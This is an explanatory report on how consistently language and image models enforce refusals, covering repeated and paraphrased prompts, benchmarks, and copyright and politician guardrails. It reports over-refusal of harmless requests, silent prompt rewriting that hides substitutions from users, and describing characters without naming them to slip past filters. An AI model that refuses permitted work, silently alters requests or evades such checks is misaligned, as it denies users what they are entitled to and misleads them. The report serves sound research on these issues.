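|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Anonto and colleagues' main conclusion is that a model can refuse more often without contradicting itself more. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but about 204 of Mistral's refusals counted as confused, compared with only 2 of Qwen's.

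The results in the table support the general claim that refusal rates and consistency are different things, but they are a poor basis for ranking models. Much of the contrast comes from the sensitive cut-off of 0.75, which lies just above Mistral's average index of 0.737. The researchers also placed a safety instruction around every prompt, which may help explain why the Llama 2 models refused about 60% of them. The index requires data on how a model processes each token, and the paper does not explain how the team obtained these data for the three OpenAI models.

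When *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reworded its line about a supreme court, refusals by Apertus rose from 29 to 55 out of 200, so at least 26 decisions changed with the new wording. Refusals by Google's Gemma fell from 43 to 34, which suggests that the same rewording can push two models in opposite directions.

The wording of the operator's system prompt also affects how often a model refuses. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 of their biology prompts, using four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro, depending on the model. Not all of this variation is inconsistency, since a system prompt can legitimately tell a model who its users are. But a user who has learned what one product refuses may find that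 another product built on the same model behaves differently.

### What is known about current models

Most tests of over-refusal count refusals without repeating the requests. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) was the first test set devoted to the problem. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues, OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safeguards also tended to refuse harmless prompts more often.

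XSTest is now too easy to reveal much about the leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models in August 2026. The table gives the refusal rates on XSTest, on a difficult subset of OR-Bench, and on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | Mixed decisions when repeated |
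|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 11.0% |

For the last column, Jordan took every prompt that a model had refused, except the clearly harmful ones, and sent it four more times. A prompt counts as mixed if the model refused it in at least one of the new tries but not all of them. Most refusals were stable by this measure.

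These percentages are not comparable to Larsen's flip rates, because Jordan repeated only prompts that the model had already refused once. They also exclude any prompt that the model refused at first and then answered on all four new tries. And they depend on how Jordan counted tries on which the two judges disagreed. Under other reasonable counting rules, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%. Jordan advises readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude and not to rank the models by them.

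The table also covers only refusals that the models wrote. A separate classifier blocked 794 prompts before Claude Opus 5 could finish answering, slightly more than the 790 that the model refused. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, in addition to the 6.2% that the model refused. Jordan did not repeat the blocked prompts, so did not measure how consistent the classifier's decisions are.

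Refusal rates for the same model vary widely with the task. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. But Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate environments such as games in text. The later Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of them. Claude Fable 5.1 had almost the same overall rate, but it refused 374 of the 526 items about code and only 11 of the 334 about games. A user who tried only the games would be misled about what the model refuses.

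The largest gap in the evidence is in how models handle paraphrases. The newest models that Anonto and colleagues tested date from 2025, and Jordan repeated the prompts without rewording them. Providers publish over-refusal scores in their safety reports, such as OpenAI's for image generation in GPT-4o, but these are averages over a test set and cannot show how often a model changes its decision on the same request.

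### Chance near the boundary

The simplest cause of changed decisions is random sampling. In the earlier example, a model can begin its answer with only two words, one that refuses and one that complies. If the refusing word scores 1 higher, 20 tries at a temperature of 1 will almost certainly include both decisions. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduces that chance to about 50%. If the refusing word scores 5 higher, the chance is only about 13% even at a temperature of 1. Sampling therefore affects requests near the boundary much more than those the model clearly refuses.

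Larsen's data fit this account. The average flip rate of the four models rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The requests and the number of tries were the same, so this is good evidence that sampling causes many of the flips. But sampling doesn't explain all of them, since Qwen 3 8B had a flip rate of 12.0% even at temperature 0, and its rate hardly rose between 0.3 and 1 (from 17.6% to 18.4%).

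Larsen also found that decisions were less stable for requests that more often got full answers, with correlations from −0.47 to −0.70 depending on the model. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, which weakens the evidence. The models refused most requests nearly every time, so a request that sometimes got a full answer usually had mixed decisions.

### Alarming words

A model may also react to a single word rather than to what the user wants, so it can decide differently on two paraphrases when only one contains the word. Unlike random variation, this produces the same mistake every time.

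In one example from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a user asked for code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term. Several larger models refused, while smaller versions correctly treated the request as harmless. More capable models therefore do not necessarily make fewer mistakes of this kind, and the researchers suggest that additional safety training may be the reason.

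Training examples may teach models to react to individual risky words. Developers often train models on refusals that begin with a stock sentence and then give a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares this with training on the reason alone. Models trained with the stock sentence reacted more strongly when the researchers deleted a single risky word from a prompt. Models trained on reasons alone responded to longer, more meaningful parts of the prompt and refused fewer harmless requests.

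The repetition of the sentence seems to matter as well as its content. Models still refused harmless requests more often when the researchers replaced the stock sentence with a neutral one that did not mention safety. Varying the sentence reduced these refusals, but not as much as removing it. A plausible explanation is that models can easily link a fixed opening to particular words, while a reason has to fit the request.

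Larsen found that decisions on harmful requests tended to be more stable when the requests contained alarming words such as "bomb" or "hack", though the correlation was weak (0.18). Anonto and colleagues report a similar pattern for harmless prompts. Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of one group of risky-sounding paraphrases and 4.2% of a group of safe-sounding ones, but the refusals in the risky-sounding group were less likely to count as confused (28% against 59%). These last two percentages come from only about 18 and 32 refusals, so they are very uncertain.

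### Rules with more than one reading

Ambiguity in the written rules may cause some of the inconsistency. Providers increasingly use another model to judge whether an answer follows a rule, then train on those judgements. If the rule has several reasonable readings, similar cases can receive opposite judgements, and the model being trained gets inconsistent feedback.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such problems in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and compared the answers of twelve models. The answers differed widely for more than 70,000 of the requests.

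The researchers then gave three models the entire Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The three models agreed only moderately (Fleiss' κ, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42).

In one case, Gemini and Claude disagreed about the tested model's refusal to help a user retell a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. The Model Spec has support for both readings. Gemini approved the refusal because the document lets a model push back politely when a request seems to run against the user's interests. Claude considered it a violation because the document also lets users transform text they supply.

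Other problems were conflicts between principles. Under the Model Spec, models should assume users have good intentions but also avoid giving dangerous help. If a question could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, either answering or refusing can break one of these principles. In a sample of requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed sharply, all five models failed the compliance check 5.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% for a random sample.

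The same difficulty affects the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned them into 56 rules and asked five open models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. The result suggests that broad principles are hard to apply consistently, but it doesn't describe Anthropic's current rules, because the company has since replaced that document.

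Neither study shows that unclear rules cause a deployed model to change its decisions. To show that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on clear and unclear versions of a rule and then repeat the same requests. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a different kind of decision. It gave models realistic choices between a safe option and a gamble, then varied details that should not matter. In three cases where a bad result had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, the point at which a model switched to the gamble moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In three cases without one, it moved by 0.15 to 0.24. The paper tentatively suggests that models are steady when one rule clearly applies, and otherwise decide afresh each time which rule to follow.

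### Technical remedies

Lowering the temperature is the easiest way to reduce flips. In Larsen's data, the flip rate at temperature 0 was less than half the rate at temperature 1. But this only removes randomness, so a model that wrongly refuses a request because of one word will then refuse it every time.

A system can also decide the same request several times and follow the majority, as Larsen recommends when the stakes are high. For Llama at temperature 1, the majority of three tries matched the majority of five 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single try. Voting helps least where decisions are most uncertain. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, a vote of three raises the refusal rate to 97%, and the chance that two users receive different decisions falls from 18% to about 5%. If the model refuses 60% of the time, the chance of different decisions falls only from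 48% to 46%. A vote of three also takes three times as much computation as a single decision.

Changes to training could reduce inconsistency caused by wording as well as by chance. In *Refuse without Refusal*, training on reasons without stock refusals reduced false refusals. Larsen proposes consistency training, which penalises inconsistent refusals directly, but did not test it. Such training would need a second goal, because a model could avoid the penalty by refusing everything.

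With OpenAI's safe completions, the model tries to meet the user's legitimate need while leaving out dangerous details, instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. This could make the boundary less abrupt, since two paraphrases of a request that fall on either side of it might both receive a limited answer.

Partial help of this kind is already common. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six families, and 39% of the refusals included safer information or advice. When they collected answers to 138 of the prompts a second time, each model's overall refusal style hardly changed. But these were averages across many prompts, so they do not show whether each prompt received the same decision twice.

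Safe completions also make consistency harder to measure, because researchers label them differently. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts a safer alternative as an explicit refusal only if the model also declines the request. Under Jordan's labelling instructions, offering a different task is a refusal. A provider that adopted safe completions could therefore report fewer refusals, or fewer flips, partly because of how researchers label the answers.

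A provider can also give a classifier the written policy with each request, and can then change a rule without retraining the classifier. But this works only if the policy is clear enough to apply. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three capable models given the same document often reached different verdicts.

He and colleagues tested two ways to reduce such disagreement. One was to tell the five judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or according to its purpose. This usually brought their verdicts closer together, though the best instruction depended on the rule. The other was to rewrite the rule. A program proposed new wordings, and one model judged answers under twelve different methods of interpretation borrowed from law. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy:

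H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the twelve judgements with a given verdict, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. H is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. If one judgement differs from the other eleven, H is about 0.41.

Rewriting the rules reduced average entropy for all five tested on 5,000 new conversations. The largest drop was from 0.413 to 0.033. The rule with the most remaining disagreement dropped from 0.345 to 0.096. The experiment measured agreement about whether answers complied, not the consistency of refusals, and it used one model in twelve roles rather than twelve independent judges.

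Revising a rule to increase agreement can also change its meaning. One rule required every answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised version only prohibits promoting or condoning them. A judge who reads the original rule literally would fail a weather forecast, which plainly satisfies the new rule. This helps explain why disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a neutral answer about slavery could pass under the new rule and fail under the old one, so the provider would still have to decide which rule it wanted.

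## How evenly are rules on copyrighted characters and logos enforced?

Requests for copyrighted text produced the least stable decisions in Larsen's tests of language models. Image generators are also uneven, and whether one draws a protected character depends heavily on the service and on whether the user names the character. Many services are far stricter about superheroes than about company logos. The most detailed evidence comes from Hoag and colleagues, who tested fourteen image generators in March 2026.

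### How the benchmark works

The researchers work for Sony AI and its parent, Sony Group, which owns films, music and games and so has an interest in strict guardrails. One character they tested, Aloy, is from a game series Sony publishes. However, they publish their method in detail and state that the results are not an assessment of legal risk.

The benchmark covers 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, 43 comic, cartoon and manga characters, 39 company logos, 38 superheroes and villains, and 35 video game characters. The researchers call all of these intellectual property (IP). Each subject appears in nine prompts. Three include the subject's name, and two of those add a description. The other six describe the subject without naming it, in about 30 words, in about 60 words or as a list of keywords.

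The results rest on two measures:

refusal rate = (prompts refused) / (all prompts)

occurrence rate = (prompts that produced recognisable IP) / (all prompts)

A vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, checks whether a picture contains recognisable IP. It is not given the prompt or the subject's name. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a system can also return a picture in which the vision-language model finds no recognisable IP.

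The researchers asked for a second picture if the system had not refused the first time, but they do not report how often the second decision differed, so neither measure is a flip rate. The benchmark also contains no requests for original characters, so it cannot measure over-refusal.

### Differences between services

The table's last column is calculated from the two before it. It gives the approximate share of delivered pictures, excluding refusals, that contained recognisable IP.

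| Model | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate | Recognisable IP among delivered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 22% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| OpenAI DALL-E 3 | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 52% |
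| Stability AI, three hosted models | 1% | 38–42% | 38–42% |
| Three open models run locally | 0% | 34–44% | 34–44% |

A user who switched from Stability AI's service to Amazon's would go from having almost no prompts refused to having about two in five refused. Models from the same company tend to have similar refusal rates, which suggests that they share guardrails or at least a policy.

DALL-E 3 refused only 11% of prompts, but its pictures contained recognisable IP less often than any other model's (last column). Imagen 4 refused even fewer prompts, but it produced recognisable IP more than twice as often as DALL-E 3. Silent substitution is a likely reason for DALL-E 3's low rate. OpenAI's safety report for DALL-E 3 lists five safeguards, of which only prompt rewriting specifically mentions IP. Differences in training or drawing style could also contribute.

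These figures describe the services available to developers in March 2026. Google and OpenAI have since released newer image models, and consumer apps may apply other checks. Prompts that named a subject also stated its category and franchise, which may have raised the refusal rates a little. The researchers presume that intellectual property was the reason for the refusals because they found nothing overtly explicit in the prompts, but they could not confirm this.

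### Errors by the detector

The detector, Qwen3-VL, was the best of fourteen candidates, but it matched the human labels on only 67.7% of 14,809 test pictures. The published scores imply that it flagged about 86% of the pictures that showed the intended subject and about 48% of those that did not. Some of the flags in the second group were not real mistakes, because people had labelled each picture by whether it showed one particular subject, while the detector looked for any character, celebrity or logo. For example, if a picture showed a different superhero from the intended one, flagging it would count as an error.

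The detector's false alarm rate must have been far below 48% on at least some of the generated pictures. FLUX.1-dev, an open model, refused no requests, and the detector found recognisable IP in only 1% of the pictures the model made from keyword lists about celebrities.

The detector's accuracy thus varies with the kind of picture, and nobody has measured it on the pictures these services generated, so the exact occurrence rates are uncertain. A large gap between two services is more trustworthy, since both received the same prompts and the same detector judged their pictures. Comparisons between kinds of subject are weaker, because the detector may recognise logos more reliably than actors. The refusal rates do not depend on the detector.

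### Names and descriptions

Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of the prompts that named the subject. Most of the prompts they did not refuse were for logos, so they refused almost every prompt that named a character or celebrity. Adding a description to the name made little difference.

Models refused far less often when a prompt described the subject instead of naming it. Across all fourteen models, the average refusal rate was 7% to 8% for descriptions, while the overall averages imply a rate of about 21% for prompts with names. Gen-4 Image's rate fell from about 80% with a name to about 7% for 60-word descriptions.

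This pattern suggests that the strictest services rely largely on checking the request for names, since a check of the finished picture would not depend on whether the user had typed one. Even a perfect check of the picture would leave some difference between named and described subjects, because descriptions produce the intended subject less often. Recognisable IP appeared for about 50% of prompts with names and 27% to 28% of descriptions.

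The form of the description also affects how often models refuse. Titan refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones. Nano Banana refused 39% of the 30-word descriptions of celebrities and 34% of the 60-word ones, but only 4% of the keyword lists about the same people. Longer texts contain different details, so these are not true paraphrases, but a user who wanted a picture of the same person could hardly have predicted such a gap.

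A user who describes a character without naming it may be trying to get round a rule, or may have no particular character in mind. In the second case, the user may receive a protected character without asking for one. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how easily this happens, in tests of 50 popular characters, mainly on an open model called Playground v2.5. That model produced about 60% of the characters when prompted with their names and about 48% when prompted with only a 60-word description. For some characters, two generic words were enough.

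The likely cause is the training data. The researchers ranked words by how often they appeared with a character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures. Words chosen this way were the most effective at producing the character without its name. When a few ordinary words appear mostly in captions for one famous character, a model trained on those captions tends to draw that character if a prompt contains those words.

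*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* (2024) also found that rewriting a request was an insufficient safeguard by itself. DALL-E's rewriting step replaces a character's name with a longer and supposedly more generic description. If that description keeps the character's distinctive features, the model may draw the character anyway. Rewriting worked better when combined with negative prompts, which steer the generator away from listed features.

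The researchers gave each safeguard two scores. The first counted how many of the 50 characters a detector still recognised. The second estimated whether the picture kept the general traits the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse when the request was for Mickey Mouse. The second score is necessary because a system that returned random pictures would protect every character but be useless. Hoag and colleagues have no such score, so their results do not show whether pictures without recognisable IP were still close to what the user requested.

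The newer benchmark's rates for descriptions are lower, but that does not prove that guardrails have improved, because it includes celebrities, logos and less famous characters and uses a different detector. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote its descriptions, and some were vague or wrong, including one that gave Wonder Woman the wrong hair colour.

### Characters, celebrities and logos

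The next table shows refusal rates for prompts that give a 60-word description without a name. Each rate is based on 70 to 92 prompts.

| Model | Superheroes and villains | Comic, cartoon and manga characters | Video game characters | Celebrities | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 | 66% | 55% | 48% | 39% | 4% |
| Nova Canvas | 40% | 23% | 29% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT Image 1 | 37% | 13% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
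| DALL-E 3 | 22% | 1% | 2% | 7% | 6% |
| Gen-4 Image | 18% | 10% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 5% | 5% | 34% | 5% |

Five of the six models refused superhero prompts most often. Superheroes also had the highest average refusal rate when the researchers included prompts with names. For Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4, superheroes were the only category with a refusal rate above 5%.

The strictest services, Titan, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 Image, refused at most 2% of all logo prompts, compared with roughly 30% to 70% of prompts in the other four categories. DALL-E 3, however, refused logos more often than any other category, at 24%. Since it refused few descriptions of logos, most of those refusals probably came from prompts that named the company.

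A provider may have good reasons to treat a logo on a shop sign differently from a picture of Superman, and the law also treats trademarks and characters differently. But a user who learned from Amazon's models that logos are acceptable would wrongly expect DALL-E 3 to allow them.

Written guidance doesn't always help users predict what a model will block either. Google's guidelines for Imagen describe celebrity guardrails on both prompts and generated images. In the tests, the two Imagen models refused few celebrity prompts, and Imagen 4 produced a recognisable face or other IP for 20% of the 60-word descriptions of celebrities.

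Enforcement can look different to the user depending on the subject, as Wonder Woman and the Apple logo show. The researchers made 56 requests for each, four to each of the fourteen models. For Wonder Woman, the systems refused 15 requests and produced recognisable IP in 40, leaving one picture in which the detector recognised nothing. For the Apple logo, they refused only 4 and produced recognisable IP in 34, leaving 18 such pictures. Silent substitution may explain some of those 18, but so may vague descriptions.

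### Famous and less famous subjects

On average, services refused more famous subjects only 1.2 times as often as less famous ones, but produced recognisable IP for them 1.7 times as often. The researchers had expected a much larger difference in refusals, because a blocklist (a list of forbidden names) is likely to start with the best-known names. Refusal rates for Eastern and Western subjects were similar.

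On these figures, models refuse requests for famous characters slightly more often than requests for less famous ones, but famous characters still appear in pictures far more often. This is plausible because they also appear many more times in training data. However, the detector is better at recognising famous subjects, so the researchers warn that the 1.7 figure may be too high.

The comparison also provides little evidence about truly obscure work. Llama 3.1 8B listed the less famous subjects, so all of them were known well enough for a small language model to name. An independent artist's character might be missing from every blocklist, but it might also be too rare in the training data for a model to reproduce.

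The Gruffalo, a monster from a British picture book, lies between those extremes. Its illustrator, Axel Scheffler, is "seriously considering" legal action after seeing AI-generated pictures of the character at Oktoberfest and in Silicon Valley, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*, published in November 2026. At least one image generator must therefore have allowed such requests. This case doesn't show how often that happens, because nobody sees the requests that failed.

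### A commercial ranking

VN.ai, a start-up that checks generative AI for copyright violations, published its first quarterly ranking of 15 models in October 2026. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced studios' characters most often, according to *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про. All 15 models produced protected characters at least once without the user naming them.

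The second result is consistent with the Sony AI benchmark, in which every model produced recognisable IP for more than 10% of prompts. But measuring whether something happens "at least once" has the same weakness as a flip rate, because the chance rises with every attempt. A model that produced a protected character 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 tries.

VN.ai also measured what it calls brand safety, meaning whether a model puts a known character into an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drugs. Midjourney did so for 37% of text prompts, and MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, did so in 55% of cases when it started from an uploaded picture. These percentages are not comparable to occurrence rates, since a model could readily draw a character but refuse to show it taking drugs. VN.ai sells checks that would detect these problems, so it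 has a commercial reason to find them.

### Licences and opt-outs

A nudity filter can judge most pictures by what they show, but no one can tell just by looking at a picture of a character whether the character's owner has given permission. The studios suing Midjourney argue that it could enforce copyright with filters like those that block adult content and gore, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. A commentator in the same article objects that working out whether a picture infringes is not so simple.

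Providers can avoid some of this difficulty with a default rule. An opt-out rule lets the system draw any character until the owner objects, while an opt-in rule lets it draw only characters whose owners have agreed. Under either rule, a system that makes no mistakes can still draw one superhero and refuse another who is equally famous. Users and researchers who haven't seen the list of agreements cannot distinguish this from inconsistent enforcement.

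OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in autumn 2025 with an opt-out rule for characters, and within days announced a move towards opt-in. In the meantime, The Guardian saw Sora videos with characters from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *South Park*, *Pokémon* and *Rick and Morty*, and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, called for "immediate action". The new rule explains why Sora then refused more requests, but 404 Media also reported refusals of public-domain characters, which were mistakes because such characters need no permission under either rule.

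A licence loosens the rules, though not necessarily in every product at once. In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a $1 billion deal that included a licence for Disney characters. MediaPost's *Snow White and the Seven Prompts* reports that ChatGPT still refused when a writer then asked for a picture of Snow White. It replied that OpenAI might have rights in specific contexts but that the model could not make derivative works of Disney characters. The refusal is weak evidence about the licence, because the writer had asked for a picture unsuitable for young children, which another rule might forbid. ChatGPT's account of its own rules may also have been wrong.

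The exception ended when OpenAI shut down Sora and Disney then cancelled the planned partnership, as AI Magazine (2026) reported in August. Anyone who had learned in December that Disney characters would soon be available would have had outdated information within months.

### How complaints changed ByteDance's rules

Complaints from rights holders can also change what users are able to generate. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. The MPA's chairman said the model operated "without meaningful safeguards against infringement", and ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

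ByteDance made the promised changes when it released the model internationally in March through its video editor, CapCut. It had worked with an outside company that tests systems by trying to make them fail. According to The Next Web (2026), CapCut would block unauthorised copyrighted characters, and Seedance would reject uploaded pictures and videos containing real faces.

In August, ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding with the MPA (Jackson Chen, 2026, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*). The agreement covers both image and video models, according to *ByteDance and Hollywood reach copyright pact for AI video and image tools* (Charlene Chen, 2026). ByteDance also added safeguards to Seedance after its copyright dispute with the MPA, according to *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (TechNode, 2026).

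Some evidence suggests that the pressure worked. Фильм Про reports that VN.ai found Seedance 2.5 performed noticeably better after the studios' legal demands, though it still produced protected characters when prompts did not name them. Hoag and colleagues found the same weakness in other companies' models in March.

Protection may also depend on how users access the model. After the March release, it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards applied to developers who used Seedance through other companies' APIs, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. If they did not, a request that CapCut blocked could have succeeded on another website running the same model.

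## How evenly are rules on real people enforced?

A convincing fake picture of a real person can deceive voters or humiliate the person it shows, so providers may have reason to refuse a request even when no copyright is involved. They have changed their rules on real people several times since 2024. The most detailed study of enforcement covers the 2024 US presidential election, and smaller tests from 2025 and 2026 show that much has changed since.

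### Eight politicians on three services in 2024

Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent the same 400 prompts to three image services every week for 18 weeks, from early August to the end of November 2024, for a total of 7,200 requests per service. The services were OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and a model from StarryAI, a less-studied company with an artistic focus. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, supported the research.

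The prompts came from headlines about eight politicians: the four on the two presidential tickets (Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris and Tim Walz), President Joe Biden, and three Democrats whom the press had considered likely running mates for Harris (Andy Beshear, Mark Kelly and Josh Shapiro). The researchers collected headlines from 31 news sites, some reputable and some not, and used 25 for each politician. They had too few for some politicians, so 54 times they put the politician's name into a headline about Harris. GPT-4o then turned each headline into a description of a photograph and wrote a second version in slightly different words, which gave 200 paraphrase pairs.

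OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests it received, Stability AI blocked 14.8% and StarryAI blocked none. OpenAI's block rate understates how much it restricted requests, because it also rewrote every prompt it did not block, and developers could not turn this off. For example, a request for a photograph of Walz campaigning became a request for a "Caucasian male politician" campaigning. All the original prompts named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten ones did, and most of those only referred to a man called "Vance".

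OpenAI silently replaced named politicians with unnamed people on a large scale. Only about 0.8% of requests to OpenAI led to a picture made from a prompt that still contained a name, compared with 85% at Stability AI and 100% at StarryAI. Developers could read the rewritten prompt in the API's response, but people using a developer's app would see it only if the app displayed it. Greene and colleagues did not examine the pictures, so it is unclear how often the unnamed substitute looked like the politician.

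The researchers also measured how similar the rewritten prompts were in meaning to the originals. The weekly average never fell below 0.92 out of 1. Removing the name barely lowered the score, even though the name was probably the most important detail to the user.

### A sudden change before the election

Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, about two weeks before election day, when it began to block roughly 64% of the prompts. That was 85 times the previous week's rate, which implies a jump from about 3 blocked prompts to about 256. The heavy blocking ended two weeks after the election. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's written policy that would explain it.

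The new blocking mainly affected prompts about the candidates. Stability AI blocked 96% of the prompts about the four people on the tickets and 31.5% of those about the other four people. It may have blocked some of the latter prompts because they also mentioned a candidate. For example, one prompt about Shapiro described him as a potential running mate for Harris.

OpenAI's weekly block rate was much steadier, generally between 15% and 20%, but the blocked prompts changed from week to week. Among the prompts blocked at least once, the largest group was blocked in only one week, and about 82% were blocked in eight weeks or fewer.

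Greene and colleagues do not give the number of different prompts that OpenAI blocked, but their other figures set a minimum. If 82% of those prompts had at most 8 blocks each and the other 18% had at most 18, the average was no more than

0.82 × 8 + 0.18 × 18 = 9.8 blocks per prompt

OpenAI must therefore have blocked at least 125 different prompts, or 31% of the 400, to reach its total of 1,227 blocks. It blocked only one of them every week, so its flip rate over the 18 weekly tries was at least about 31%.

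A test that sends each prompt once a week cannot fully separate chance from updates to the system. But if the number of prompts blocked each week stays steady while the specific prompts change, chance near the boundary is a more likely cause than a change of policy. OpenAI's rewriting of prompts may have made the decisions more random, if a filter also checked the rewritten text.

Across all three services, only three prompts were blocked by the same service every week. OpenAI always blocked a prompt for a picture of Harris staging a coup against Biden. Stability AI always blocked one prompt that mentioned social media posts about drugs and sex, and another about covering up sexual harassment. It was already blocking both in August, when it allowed almost every other prompt about the same politicians, so it was probably reacting to the subject matter rather than the names.

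### Rewording a request about a politician

Greene and colleagues found that OpenAI made the same decision on both wordings of a prompt 80% of the time. But when it blocked one wording, it blocked the other only 25% of the time (a "positive agreement" of 0.25).

That definition does not fit the other numbers. With a block rate of 17.0%, it would mean that OpenAI blocked both wordings in about 4.3% of pairs (0.25 × 17.0%) and only one wording in about 25.6%. Overall agreement would then be about 74%, not 80%. The numbers do fit if positive agreement measures agreement on refusals only among pairs with at least one block.

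On that reading, simple algebra recovers the shares that the paper leaves out. Let a be the share of pairs with both wordings blocked and b the share with only one blocked. Then

a + b/2 = 0.170 and a / (a + b) = 0.25

The second equation gives b = 3a, so a is 6.8% and b is 20.4%. The next table applies the same method to Stability AI's paraphrase pairs and to the comparison between the two companies. Greene and colleagues published the agreement figures, but the shares and kappas are a recalculation.

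| | OpenAI, two wordings | Stability AI, two wordings | OpenAI and Stability AI, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocked | 6.8% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Only one blocked | 20.4% | 0.6% | 26.0% |
| Neither blocked | 72.8% | 84.9% | 71.1% |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 99% | 74% |
| Agreement on refusals | 25% | 96% | 10% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The kappas for paraphrases rest on the assumption that each company blocked the two sets of wordings equally often. The published figures are also rounded, so the last kappa could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.04.

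If OpenAI blocked one wording, it blocked the other about 40% of the time, not 25% as the paper states. A user who reworded a blocked request would get a picture more often than not, but almost never if the new prompt still named the politician. OpenAI's decisions were not purely random, since random blocking at the same rate would have produced about 9% agreement on refusals. But the researchers sent each wording only once a week, so some of the disagreement was due to chance rather than wording.

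Stability AI's decisions hardly changed when a prompt was paraphrased. A rule triggered by names would produce this result, because both versions of a prompt named the same people. The company's decisions were, however, very inconsistent over time.

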